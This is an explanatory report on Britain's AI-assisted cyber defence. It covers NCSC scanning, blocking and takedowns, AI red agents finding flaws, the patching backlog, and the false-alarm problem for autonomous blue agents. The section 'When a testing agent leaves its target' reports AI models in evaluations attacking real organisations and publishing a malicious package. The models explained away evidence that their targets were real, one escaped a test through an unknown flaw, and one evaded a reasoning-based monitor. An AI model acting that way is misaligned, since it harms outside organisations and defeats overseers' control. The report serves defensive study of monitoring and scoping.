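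AI could write a test for a new flaw within hours, or work out which hospital owns an unlabelled machine. The planned NERV Centre may take on some of this work. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* mentions a recent flaw in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. The flaw led several governments to take official websites offline until they had patched them. A better scanner could have listed the exposed British sites sooner, but their owners would still have had to install the patch.

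### Early Warning

Early Warning is a free service that tells organisations about signs of trouble on their networks. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names. The NCSC gathers reports, which it calls events, from public, commercial and secret sources. An event might record that a computer at a given address has contacted a server known to control malware. Software matches the events to the registered addresses and sends each organisation a daily notice about possible break-ins, suspicious activity or exposed flaws.

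*Active Cyber Defence*, an NCSC report on 2022, says the service took in 1.49 billion events that year and passed on 32.8 million, or about 2%. techUK reports that by the 2026 annual review the service was sending more than 50 million in twelve months, and enrolment had risen by 52%. HSToday put the previous year's enrolment at 13,178 organisations, so the total is now probably about 20,000.

The service also told 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises, according to ITPro. If all of them were members, they would make up more than 40% of its membership. In 2022 the NCSC warned 570 organisations, or 7% of members, about active malware, so the newer figure probably includes weaker signs of a break-in. One infected computer can generate a new event every day, so the 50 million events do not represent 50 million separate attacks.

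The 2022 report has better evidence that the warnings help. Many organisations accidentally leave Windows Remote Desktop, which lets staff control an office computer from elsewhere, open to the internet. On average, members who received an alert left it open for 19.7 days, compared with 49.3 days at addresses outside the service. Malware also lasted about 70% as long on members' machines. Some of the difference may be because organisations that sign up for security warnings are probably more careful to begin with.

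Even members ignore some warnings. In 2022 the NCSC was still reporting infections with Conficker, a malicious program from 2008, at 2,869 addresses.

About 20,000 members receive 50 million events a year, an average of about 2,500 each. A language model could reduce a member's events to a short list of laptops to disconnect, with the most urgent first. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which discusses work with the NCSC, lists better threat detection and system hardening among the ways AI could help defenders. But a small council with no technician would still need someone to disconnect the laptop, unless it let an agent act inside its network.

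### Blocking malicious sites

When someone types the name of a website, their computer gets the site's numerical address from a domain name system (DNS) server and then connects to it. Protective DNS first checks the name against a list of malicious domains. If the name is on the list, the server doesn't return the address, so the browser can't connect. This can also stop malware already on a computer from communicating with the criminals who control it.

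In 2022 the NCSC's service for the public sector handled 810 billion lookups and refused 11 billion, which were for 420,000 domains. The count of refusals overstates the number of attacks, because a single phone infected with Flubot, a malicious program for Android, often made more than 20,000 refused lookups a day. The NCSC suspects that organisations' own security equipment caused many others.

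Since then the NCSC has extended blocking to the public through its Share and Defend scheme. The agency compiles a list of malicious domains and sends it to internet providers, which add the domains to their DNS filters. The Record's *New UK system will see ISPs benefit from same protections* reports that the data comes from banks, security companies and some feeds that only intelligence agencies can see. Providers choose whether to take part, and BT, Vodafone and TalkTalk are among those that do, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC and BT block a billion dangerous clicks*.

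The total in Security on Screen's *Almost one billion attempts to access malicious sites blocked* (2025) covers less than a year and may count the same infected device many times. The filter is also easy to avoid, because a customer can switch to another DNS provider and malware can connect to an IP address without looking up a name.

AI could spot malicious domains earlier. In 2022 Nominet, the company that then ran the public sector service, was already using software to look for misspelt brand names and other suspicious patterns. In two months its new feed blocked more than 20,000 domains that no other source had flagged. A language model could also read the site itself, but it could not reliably tell what the owner of an empty new site intended. Hacked sites would still pose a dilemma. If criminals hide a fake bank login on a florist's website, blocking the domain protects the bank's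 customers but also blocks the florist's own pages.

### Taking fraudulent sites down

Blocking a fraudulent site in Britain leaves it open to people in other countries, so the NCSC also tries to have it removed. Members of the public forward suspicious emails, and Netcraft also searches for fakes itself. Once Netcraft has confirmed a fraud, it asks the hosting company or the site's owner to take the site down.

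Netcraft carried out 1.2 million takedowns with the NCSC over the past year and says more than half of phishing addresses, which trick people into giving away passwords, disappeared within an hour. Fake shops last longer, probably because they look genuine until customers complain that nothing has arrived. In 2022 the median fake shop hosted in Britain stayed up for 414 hours, or more than 17 days, compared with seven hours for a phishing page.

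Britain's share of the world's phishing pages fell from about 5% in 2016 to between 1% and 2%. The NCSC says it cannot directly attribute the fall to takedowns. Levy once joked that his job was not to beat cybercrime but to "send it to France", and some of the pages may have moved abroad, where criminals can still use them to cheat British victims.

AI could find fake sites and write removal requests faster, but it could not make an uncooperative foreign host answer them. Criminals can also use AI to replace lost sites more cheaply.

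### An outside evaluation and what has changed since

The fullest independent evaluation is now nearly eight years old. In *UK Active Cyber Defence*, a King's College London study, Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) concluded that the programme had brought real benefits to the public sector and that no major technical obstacle prevented its expansion. They relied heavily on the NCSC's own figures, and noted that the government did not publish the programme's cost and that nobody could fully determine what would have happened without it.

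Several of their warnings apply even more strongly to an AI shield. A central hub for threat data could become a single point of failure. Attackers might corrupt the data used to train the software, and people would need to know the reason for each classification to justify acting on it.

In 2019 the NCSC's website checks covered only the public sector. Stevens and colleagues wanted bodies such as the Charity Commission to run any wider checks, so that organisations would not have to report their weaknesses to an intelligence agency. The NCSC has since begun its own scans of systems across the country, and its block lists now protect ordinary households.

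In August 2024 the NCSC promised to provide only services that the market could not, and to try to hand over most successful new ones within three years (Whitehouse and Ellison, *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*). Cyber Shield only partly fits that plan, because industry will build the tools but the NCSC will provide the central platform.

### When the block list is wrong

According to Muncaster, Cyber Shield would automatically block malicious networks as well as domains. Blocking a network is less precise, because hundreds of unrelated websites can share one IP address. Even a list of domains will contain mistakes. The NCSC's chapter on protective DNS in 2022 gives no rate for wrongful blocks, so the error rates and time limits below are invented for illustration.

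Suppose the national list adds 420,000 domains a year, the number the public sector service blocked in 2022. If 0.1% of them are legitimate, the list cuts off 420 harmless sites a year. That rises to 2,100 at 0.5% and 4,200 at 1%. Even software that rarely makes mistakes could reach the 0.5% rate. If it checked 10 million harmless sites in a year and wrongly flagged about one in 4,800, it would block 2,100 of them.

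The number of sites cut off at any moment also depends on how long each mistake lasts. The table assumes 2,100 mistakes a year, spread evenly. Where appeals exist, it assumes that half of the owners appeal and get their sites back after two days, while the other half never notice the block.

| Rule | Average length of a wrongful block | Legitimate sites cut off at once |
|---|---|---|
| No appeals or time limit | Permanent | 2,100 after one year, 4,200 after two |
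| Appeals only | Permanent for half the owners | About 1,050 after one year, and rising |
| 30-day limit only | 30 days | About 170 |
| 30-day limit and appeals | 16 days | About 90 |
| 7-day limit and appeals | 4.5 days | About 26 |

Time limits help more owners than appeals do here, because they also help those who don't know their site is blocked. An owner could easily miss the block, since the site would load normally if their own provider doesn't use the list. A page telling visitors why they can't reach the site would help more owners find out.

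The benefit disappears if the same software repeats its mistake. If it wrongly renewed 80% of these blocks each time they expired, blocks with a 30-day limit and no appeals would last 150 days on average, and about 860 sites would be cut off at any one time. A different model or a person would therefore have to check the renewals.

Short time limits on blocks also let criminals back online sooner. This matters little for phishing, because most phishing pages would be gone before a seven-day block ended, but servers that control malware may need longer blocks. The totals also don't show how much each site matters. One wrongful block on a payment service could do more harm than hundreds on little-used sites, so essential services should probably be on a list of sites that software cannot block without a person's approval.

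### A spy agency that scans and filters

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 allowed GCHQ to advise the government on information security. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 let it advise businesses and the public too. According to Stevens and colleagues, GCHQ can draw on secret intelligence when it gives this advice. In 2019 neither GCHQ nor the NCSC could order a company to follow the advice, so takedowns began as requests.

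Scanning other people's computers raises a different legal question, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authority. Any visitor can request a public page from a server, so the NCSC's basic scans probably raise little difficulty. Trying a factory-set password or running an exploit to confirm a flaw would be much harder to defend without the owner's permission. AI agents are good at those steps, and the NCSC said from the start that its scans would become more complex. In its public explanation of the scanning, the NCSC does not say which law authorises it.

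The NCSC says it labels its probes where possible, tests them before use and lets owners opt out. It stores each server's full response, but designs its requests to collect as little personal data as possible and removes any it finds. Private companies already sell similar scan results, so the intrusion seems small.

The bigger worry is who else can use a national list of vulnerable computers. GCHQ also hacks foreign computers, and the explanation does not cover whether GCHQ's other teams may see the scan results.

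DNS lookups are more sensitive, because they can reveal that someone has visited the website of a cancer charity or a trade union. Share and Defend reduces the privacy risk by sending the list to the providers, so they can filter traffic without sending their customers' lookups to GCHQ. The King's researchers expected the NCSC to receive only summary figures, such as how many phishing clicks a provider had stopped. They also wanted the Information Commissioner to ensure that personal data did not reach GCHQ's intelligence systems. Cyber Shield could weaken this protection if its agents needed raw lookups to learn about new attacks.

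Privacy groups raised another objection in 2016, when newspapers wrote of a "Great British Firewall" like China's system of internet censorship. The King's researchers called the comparison misleading but thought the concern legitimate. The NCSC replied that it would share only data about cyber security threats, and that this would make the system hard to use for anything else. The researchers pointed out that other kinds of filtering would still be possible, and wanted to know how the NCSC would protect human rights.

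Wrongful blocks are harder to challenge when the evidence comes from secret sources. If a domain was listed because of an intelligence feed, the NCSC may be unable to show the owner the evidence. A security-cleared reviewer independent of GCHQ could examine the evidence on the owner's behalf, but at national scale the reviewer would need enough staff to decide within days.

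## AI agents that look for security flaws

The NCSC's national scanner examines only what a computer shows to any visitor. A red agent has the owner's permission to read a program's code or try to break in, so it can find flaws that nobody knew about. In 2026 British officials tried this on government software, while American AI companies did it on a much larger scale. AI found flaws quickly and cheaply, but people struggled to check and repair them as quickly.

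### How a red agent works

Suppose a council wants to check the website where residents renew their parking permits for security flaws. It first gives the agent the website's code and a test copy of the site containing records of invented residents, and lists what the agent must leave alone, such as the company that handles card payments.

The agent then reads the code, experiments on the copy, or does both. The code shows how the program handles a request, but not how the council has set up the server it runs on. When the AI Security Institute tested its own cloud computing system, agents that probed the running system found a configuration mistake that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. Analysing the source code, which had looked like the easy option, took the most staff time because only experienced engineers could tell which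 reports mattered.

On the parking site, the agent might notice that the program never checks whether a permit belongs to the person asking to see it. To confirm the suspected flaw, the agent logs in to the copy as one invented resident and asks for another's permit. If the page appears, the flaw is real. If some other part of the system blocks the request, the agent drops the report or marks it as less serious.

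The agent also has to rank what it finds. A flaw that reveals home addresses to anyone with an account is more urgent than one that an attacker could use only from inside the council's offices.

Finally, the agent drafts a repair, which here might be two lines of code that check whose permit it is. It runs the site's usual tests and repeats its attack to check that the attack now fails. A developer at the council then reads the change and decides whether to release it. This review matters because a repair can break something the tests don't cover. Here, it might lock out staff who need to look up other people's permits.

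### The trials on British government code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the government's technology department, ran weekly hackathons for about a month in 2026. Teams from nine government organisations worked with AISI and NCSC specialists, using frontier models to search the government's published code for security flaws. Published code was a convenient place to start because departments could send it to an AI company with little extra checking, and attackers could already read it.

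GC3 let each team build its own tools, according to the UK government's case study. One team passed each repository (the store of a program's code) through six AI stages, each of which challenged the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. A member of the team still checked every line before reporting anything further. Another team ran ordinary scanning programs first, then had models follow up the leads and work out whether several small flaws could be combined into one attack. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for a model.

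The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. Some of the findings were flaws that departments already knew about and had guarded against in other ways. Others were new, but the case study doesn't give the number. In the worst case it describes, an outsider could have made a government system run their code by posting a specially written comment on a project's public code page. The project supported a key digital service, and the attacker might then have stolen access keys and altered its code. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

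In early November, the NCSC's annual review credited Project DROMOS with finding "hundreds" of potential issues. On 1 December the government confirmed that the project had identified over 1,300 vulnerabilities in 18 departments, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. Citing parliamentary documents, Moise (2026), in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie*, gives an exact figure of 1,352 in 548 repositories and attributes the findings to two pilots.

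The hackathons were probably one of those pilots. GC3 had announced a second phase with more departments, and the newspaper report that led to the confirmation described a flaw very similar to the one above. If the hackathons were one of the pilots, the other found about 945 flaws.

The government says all the critical flaws in DROMOS have been fixed too. According to the parliamentary documents, the pilots identified and helped to fix the 1,352, which may not mean that departments have repaired every one. None of these accounts gives the number of false alarms.

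The government is spending another £24 million to extend AI-powered defences to more systems. Critics say that occasional scans cannot keep up with attackers who search all day, according to IT之家's *英国政府用 AI 对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出 1300 多个安全漏洞*. They have a point, since programmers keep changing their code, and a system that passes a scan in June may have new flaws by December. Departments could address this by running an agent on every change before they release it. At £32 per finding, they could probably afford the tokens, but they might not have enough people to read the reports.

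### What Project Glasswing found

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the largest public test of how well AI finds security flaws. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Outsiders can't check that total because the partners mostly examined their own software.

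The results for open-source software are easier to examine. Anyone can read and reuse this kind of software, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had said.

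The model is evidently better at spotting a flaw than at judging how serious it is. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the model's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. The model rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with deciding which flaws to fix, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own public register.

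Some maintainers have had much worse results. Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on the file transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 by early November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 19 of them were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Curl may be an unusually hard test, because programmers have examined its code for decades. Stenberg may also be applying a stricter standard than the security firms did, since a programmer can agree that a mistake exists without agreeing that it puts anyone at risk.

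The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. The British hackathons partly support his view, since GC3 concluded that process design mattered more than the choice of model.

### The October flaws in PHP

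In August the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, the language that by one estimate runs about 70% of the world's websites. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over a web server without a password. Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that Wiz, a Google-owned security company, independently found the same flaws a few weeks later, also with AI.

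PHP's developers prepared a fix in secret for about two months, with help from OpenAI, Wiz and others. Details leaked on 20 October, a day before the planned release. Government sites went offline, including those of the Paris police and the Dutch parliament. Australia's cyber security agency said it knew of no attacks that used the flaws, according to Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026).

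The case supports using red agents, because the flaws had been in PHP for decades and defenders found them before any known attacker did. Wiz said that showing how to exploit them was at the edge of what human researchers could do. But two companies found the same flaws within weeks of each other, so a criminal with a similar model might have found them next. That makes two months a long time to rely on secrecy.

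### The patch wave

In May the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). Computer Weekly quotes him predicting a "forced correction" of the industry's technical debt, the shortcuts and postponed maintenance that companies have let build up in their software.

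The number of flaws discovered doubled in the year to October, partly because of AI, according to VulnCheck research reported in Republic World's *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say*. Repairs have not sped up to match. Someone has to check that each flaw is real, write a fix, test it and get users to install it. Serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. There is also a backlog of possible flaws to review before they are reported to maintainers. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 and had manually reviewed only about 6,000.

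OpenAI tried to avoid this problem in a scheme with the security company Trail of Bits. *Patch the Planet* (2026), from OpenAI, describes how engineers check the AI's findings before the maintainers receive them and help to write the patches. The table compares the number of reported or confirmed flaws with the number fixed. The two November rows come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with duplicates and withdrawn reports removed, and from Anthropic's later figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The last row comes from Trail of Bits' public dashboard.

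| Programme and source | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, serious flaws reported by May (Anthropic) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Glasswing, public register, early November (VulnCheck) | 5,276 | 217 | 4% |
| Glasswing, late November (EconoTimes) | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet (Trail of Bits) | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |

VulnCheck's 4% is probably too low, because Anthropic's register has lagged behind its other figures before. In September the register listed 202 fixes, while the company reported 421 on its dashboard. Even by the higher figure, nearly nine in ten flaws have no confirmed fix. Patch the Planet has done better, perhaps because it supplies people as well as reports. However, it covers only 70 codebases, and their maintainers may have been keener to take part.

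Organisations also fix flaws faster when they find them in their own code. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own software. The British departments had the same advantage in the hackathons. A water company usually buys its software, so it has to wait for the supplier's patch and then find a time when it can safely stop the equipment.

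Some unpatched flaws pose little immediate danger. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 of the year's officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Stenberg argues that the flaws AI finds tend to be unusual and hard to exploit. But most of Glasswing's findings are still secret, which may partly explain why attackers have exploited so few.

From January 2027, Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws. Until now it has generally followed the industry's custom of waiting 90 days after discovery before publishing. A shorter wait makes sense if somebody else's AI is likely to find the same flaw soon, as happened with PHP, but it also gives overloaded volunteers a third of the time to fix it.

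### What ranking and automatic repair can change

Suppose an organisation's developers have 100 hours a week for security repairs. Each repair takes five hours, so they can fix 20 flaws a week. A red agent then sends them 300 reports at once. For simplicity, assume that all 300 flaws are real and that 30 are dangerous. These numbers are invented.

If the team works through the reports in random order, it will need 15 weeks to finish, and a dangerous flaw will wait 7.5 weeks on average.

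Now suppose an agent ranks the reports and marks 60 as urgent, including 27 of the 30 dangerous ones. The team fixes those 60 in the first three weeks, and the average wait for a dangerous flaw falls to just over two weeks. The three dangerous flaws that the agent missed wait about nine weeks each and account for 40% of the total waiting time for all 30, so someone should spot-check the reports at the bottom of the list.

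Automatic repair saves time in a different way. Suppose an agent drafts every repair, and a developer needs two hours to review and test each draft. One draft in five is bad, so the developer throws it away and spends the usual five hours on the repair. The average repair then takes three hours, and the team can fix 33 flaws a week.

| Help from AI | Repairs per week | Time to clear all 300 | Average wait for a dangerous flaw |
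|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| Drafted repairs | 33 | 9 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Ranking | 20 | 15 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| Ranking and drafted repairs | 33 | 9 weeks | 1.4 weeks |

Ranking helps more than drafting here, but only because the agent marked just a fifth of the reports as urgent. If it had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, as Claude did with the flaws that Garrity examined, the "urgent" list would contain about 275 flaws. A dangerous one would wait nearly seven weeks, almost as long as with no ranking.

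If 300 new reports arrived every week, the team's backlog would grow by 267 a week even with both kinds of help, and the urgent list alone would grow by 27. To keep up, the developers would have to deal with each flaw in 20 minutes. That may be long enough to approve a small change to a parking website, but not a change to the software that controls a water pump. The organisation would have to release some repairs without a person's approval.

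It could also ask for fewer reports. GC3 found that badly scoped searches used tokens on targets of little value and that weak filtering left more work for stretched security teams. An agent that examines only the programs exposed to the internet would miss some flaws, but the security team could probably fix most of the ones the agent found.

### When a testing agent leaves its target

A red agent is built to break into systems, so if it mistakes its target, a test becomes a real attack. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had started checking its records after OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had reached Hugging Face's systems during a test. In September, Anthropic added a fourth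 incident, from January.

In all four cases Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The models were also running without the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking, as is usual in such tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped after identifying the company as real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three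 organisations affected, and neither had noticed anything.

At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but by September it had changed its mind. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the real internet, but not why they kept going. Anthropic now says the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and that they pursued their task recklessly. When its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

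The first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, probably in part because the model could reach a target in most runs and had no reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic later built a simulated test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Those models' outputs described the test as a simulation, which it was, so the rates might be different on a real network.

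In a separate British case, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Red agents on live infrastructure

The simplest precaution is to tell the agent exactly which systems it may test. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did so. When researchers reran the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 went ahead despite strong hints, so an operator can't rely on instructions alone, and the network also has to block connections to any system the agent isn't allowed to test.

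Such a list is harder to draw up for a water company than for a parking website. The water company's network may connect to computers owned by a maintenance contractor, a cloud provider and the makers of its pumps, and the company can't give an agent permission to attack those. Some old industrial controllers can also crash when a program merely probes them, so an agent could interrupt the water supply without breaking any rule.

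These are good reasons to test on a copy, but the operator will have told the agent that nothing around it is real, as the models in Anthropic's tests were told. If a contractor has left a connection between the copy and the live plant, the agent may treat the plant as part of the exercise. Someone therefore has to check for such connections before every test. The supplier's assurance is not enough, because neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection in their tests.

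Operators also can't rely on the safeguards built into public models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did, but a red agent has to attempt the same kinds of attack to do its job, and the company lets approved security professionals work without some of the safeguards. Operators therefore need separate monitoring. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the company's tests. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the internet as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

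A monitor for a power station should therefore judge an agent by the connections it makes, regardless of how the agent explains them. The monitor should also run on a machine that the agent can't reach. OpenAI's models got out of their test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and an agent that is good at finding such flaws might find one in the system that contains it.

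## AI agents that detect intruders, and when they may act alone

A blue agent watches a network for intruders and tries to stop them. An operator can test a red agent on a copy of its systems, but a blue agent has to work on the live ones, because that is where the intruders are. If it mistakes a nurse for a criminal and locks her account, she can't open her patients' records. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the AI systems in the NCSC's shield will first find weaknesses, then repair them, and only later detect and contain break-ins.

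### From a log entry to a locked account

In a hospital, a blue agent would start with the logs, the records computers keep of events such as logins, opened files and connections to other machines. Software copies these records to one place and puts them into a common format. If the blood laboratory's server doesn't send its logs there, the agent can't see an intruder on it.

The agent then looks for anomalies. Some detectors follow fixed rules and might raise an alarm after 50 wrong passwords in a minute. Others learn how each account is normally used and flag anything unusual. For example, if a receptionist works days and opens about 60 patient records a shift, the detector would flag her account for logging in from another building at 3.10 a.m. and opening 400 records in six minutes.

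An anomaly may be harmless, so the agent investigates. A language model probably helps most here, because the agent has to query, one after another, systems that store information in different ways. It might check the staff rota, the door records and the programs running on the computer. It might then find that the receptionist is not on shift and that the computer has begun sending files to an unfamiliar internet address.

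Next, the agent chooses a response. It can alert a person, cut the computer off from the network, revoke the account's access or change a setting, such as a firewall rule. It may need to do more than one of these, because revoking the account's access might not stop a program already running on the computer from sending files, and cutting off the computer would leave the intruder with a working password.

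Finally, under the federated arrangement planned for Cyber Shield, the agent would send other organisations' agents the internet address and a description of the program, but not the patients' names. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC wants agents to be able to defend systems without necessarily needing a person to intervene. Whether that is wise depends largely on how often the agents would make mistakes.

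### Why most alarms are false

Intruders, like the few important messages GCHQ searches for among millions, are so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. For example, the hospital's detector might examine a million logins a month, 20 of them made by an intruder. If it catches 95% of the intruder's logins and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise 19 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 1.9% of its alarms will be real.

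The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. If *p* is the share of logins that an intruder makes, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless logins that it flags, then:

chance that an alarm is real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Because *p* is so small, the result depends mostly on *f*. In this example, catching all 20 of the intruder's logins would raise the chance only from 1.9% to 2%. Cutting false alarms would raise it much more.

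| Harmless logins wrongly flagged | False alarms a month | True alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 19 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 19 | 66% |

The Swedish computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000, using the same proportion of hostile events. He concluded that a useful detector might have to flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000.

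The agent's investigation raises the share of alarms that are correct. If it confirms 90% of the 19 real alarms and clears 98% of the 1,000 false ones, it reports about 17 real cases and 20 false ones, so 46% of its findings are correct. An agent that locked an account after every finding would still lock out about 20 innocent people a month. The true figure could be worse, because the investigation may repeat the detector's mistakes, such as treating a temporary doctor's first night shift as suspicious.

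The hospital needs to catch only one of the 20 logins to discover the intruder. A stricter detector might therefore be enough, even if it flagged only 0.001% of harmless logins and caught only 30% of hostile ones. If its chances of catching each login were independent, it would catch at least one of the 20 in 99.9% of cases, with only about ten false alarms a month. However, it may miss the first few logins, which would delay the discovery.

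Analysts' complaints about false alarms fit this arithmetic. *99% False Positives*, a 2022 study by Bushra Alahmadi and two colleagues at Oxford University, examined security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for attacks. Many of the alarms that analysts described were technically correct but had an innocent explanation, such as an administrator doing something unusual for a good reason. Analysts need to know what is normal in the organisation to recognise such cases, so a more sensitive detector would not solve the problem. *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, warns that AI-driven defence risks becoming "automated guesswork" without this knowledge.

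### What AI has done for security teams so far

The best evidence concerns AI that assists people. In a trial that Microsoft published in 2024, experienced analysts who used its Security Copilot assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate than those without it. The gains were larger in a 2025 benchmark by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 148 analysts investigated staged alerts. Those with help from an AI agent finished 45 to 61% faster and were 22 to 29% more accurate.

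Both studies tested products whose makers were involved in the research. More importantly, a person made the decisions in each, so neither shows how often an agent working alone would isolate the wrong machine. A good estimate may not be available soon. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an American expert review, finds that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. It also predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term.

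### Why defenders can't copy attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave an explanation for that advantage in an NCSC post on 21 September 2026, *One does not simply defend agentically*. It starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always "political". Chismon mostly takes "political" to mean organisational.

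An attacker's AI agent can keep trying exploits until one works, because it can tell whether each attempt succeeded. Defenders often have no such signal. If a hospital blocks an address and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one.

A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender's mistake can disrupt systems that the organisation depends on. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives two of Chismon's examples: a patch that takes down the network staff use to work from home, and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". He concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

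Existing security practice reflects this caution. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon said that a security operations centre usually exports data from the live systems to a separate platform, looks for malicious activity there, and only then acts. Setting up such a centre takes a long time, partly because the organisation must first agree on policies and settle legal questions.

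Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks Chismon overstates how freely attackers can use AI agents. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, he says an attacker's agent might scan the wrong target or leave evidence that leads to its operator's arrest, whereas an engineer whose agent breaks a firewall does not usually face prison. The risk of arrest constrains a criminal in Manchester more than a Russian intelligence officer. Many attackers also seem willing to accept the risk, since the agentic frameworks that spread in autumn 2026 sacrifice stealth for speed.

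### Ranking a hospital's options

Chismon advised defenders to estimate how risky each defensive action is and use agents to automate the least risky first. These are often tasks in which the agent advises a person without acting on a system, such as summarising threat intelligence.

His framework has five factors. Martin lists them as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, while a security executive in Global Security Mag calls them scope, potency, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. The lists seem to match, and each factor suggests a question:

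- **Reach:** how many machines or people does the action affect?
- **Impact:** how much does it change on each of them?
- **Criticality:** how important are those systems to the organisation?
- **Predictability:** how sure can staff be of what will happen?
- **Reversibility:** how quickly and completely can they undo it?

The table applies the framework to the hospital and lists actions from safest to most dangerous. The judgements are illustrative and are not the NCSC's.

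| Action | Harm if the agent is wrong | How staff could reverse it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an alert for an analyst | A few wasted minutes | Nothing to reverse | Agent |
| Lock a receptionist's account for 30 minutes | A queue at one desk | Lift the lock or wait | Agent |
| Cut an office laptop off from the network | One person can't work | Reconnect it in minutes | Agent, which tells a person at once |
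| Block an outside address for the whole hospital | Possible loss of a supplier's service | Remove the block, once someone realises it is the cause | Person, unless the block is very short |
| Cut off the blood laboratory's server | Delayed transfusions and diagnoses | Reconnect it in minutes, but patients may already have suffered | Person, with a senior doctor |

The agent would use the same command to isolate the laptop and the laboratory server. The two machines differ only in how important they are to patients, so the agent needs an accurate list of what each machine does, which many organisations don't have.

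The last row also shows why "reversible" can mislead. Staff can restore the connection quickly, but that doesn't undo any harm to a bleeding patient who waited an hour for a blood match. It would therefore be useful to assess whether staff can undo the consequences of a command as well as the command itself.

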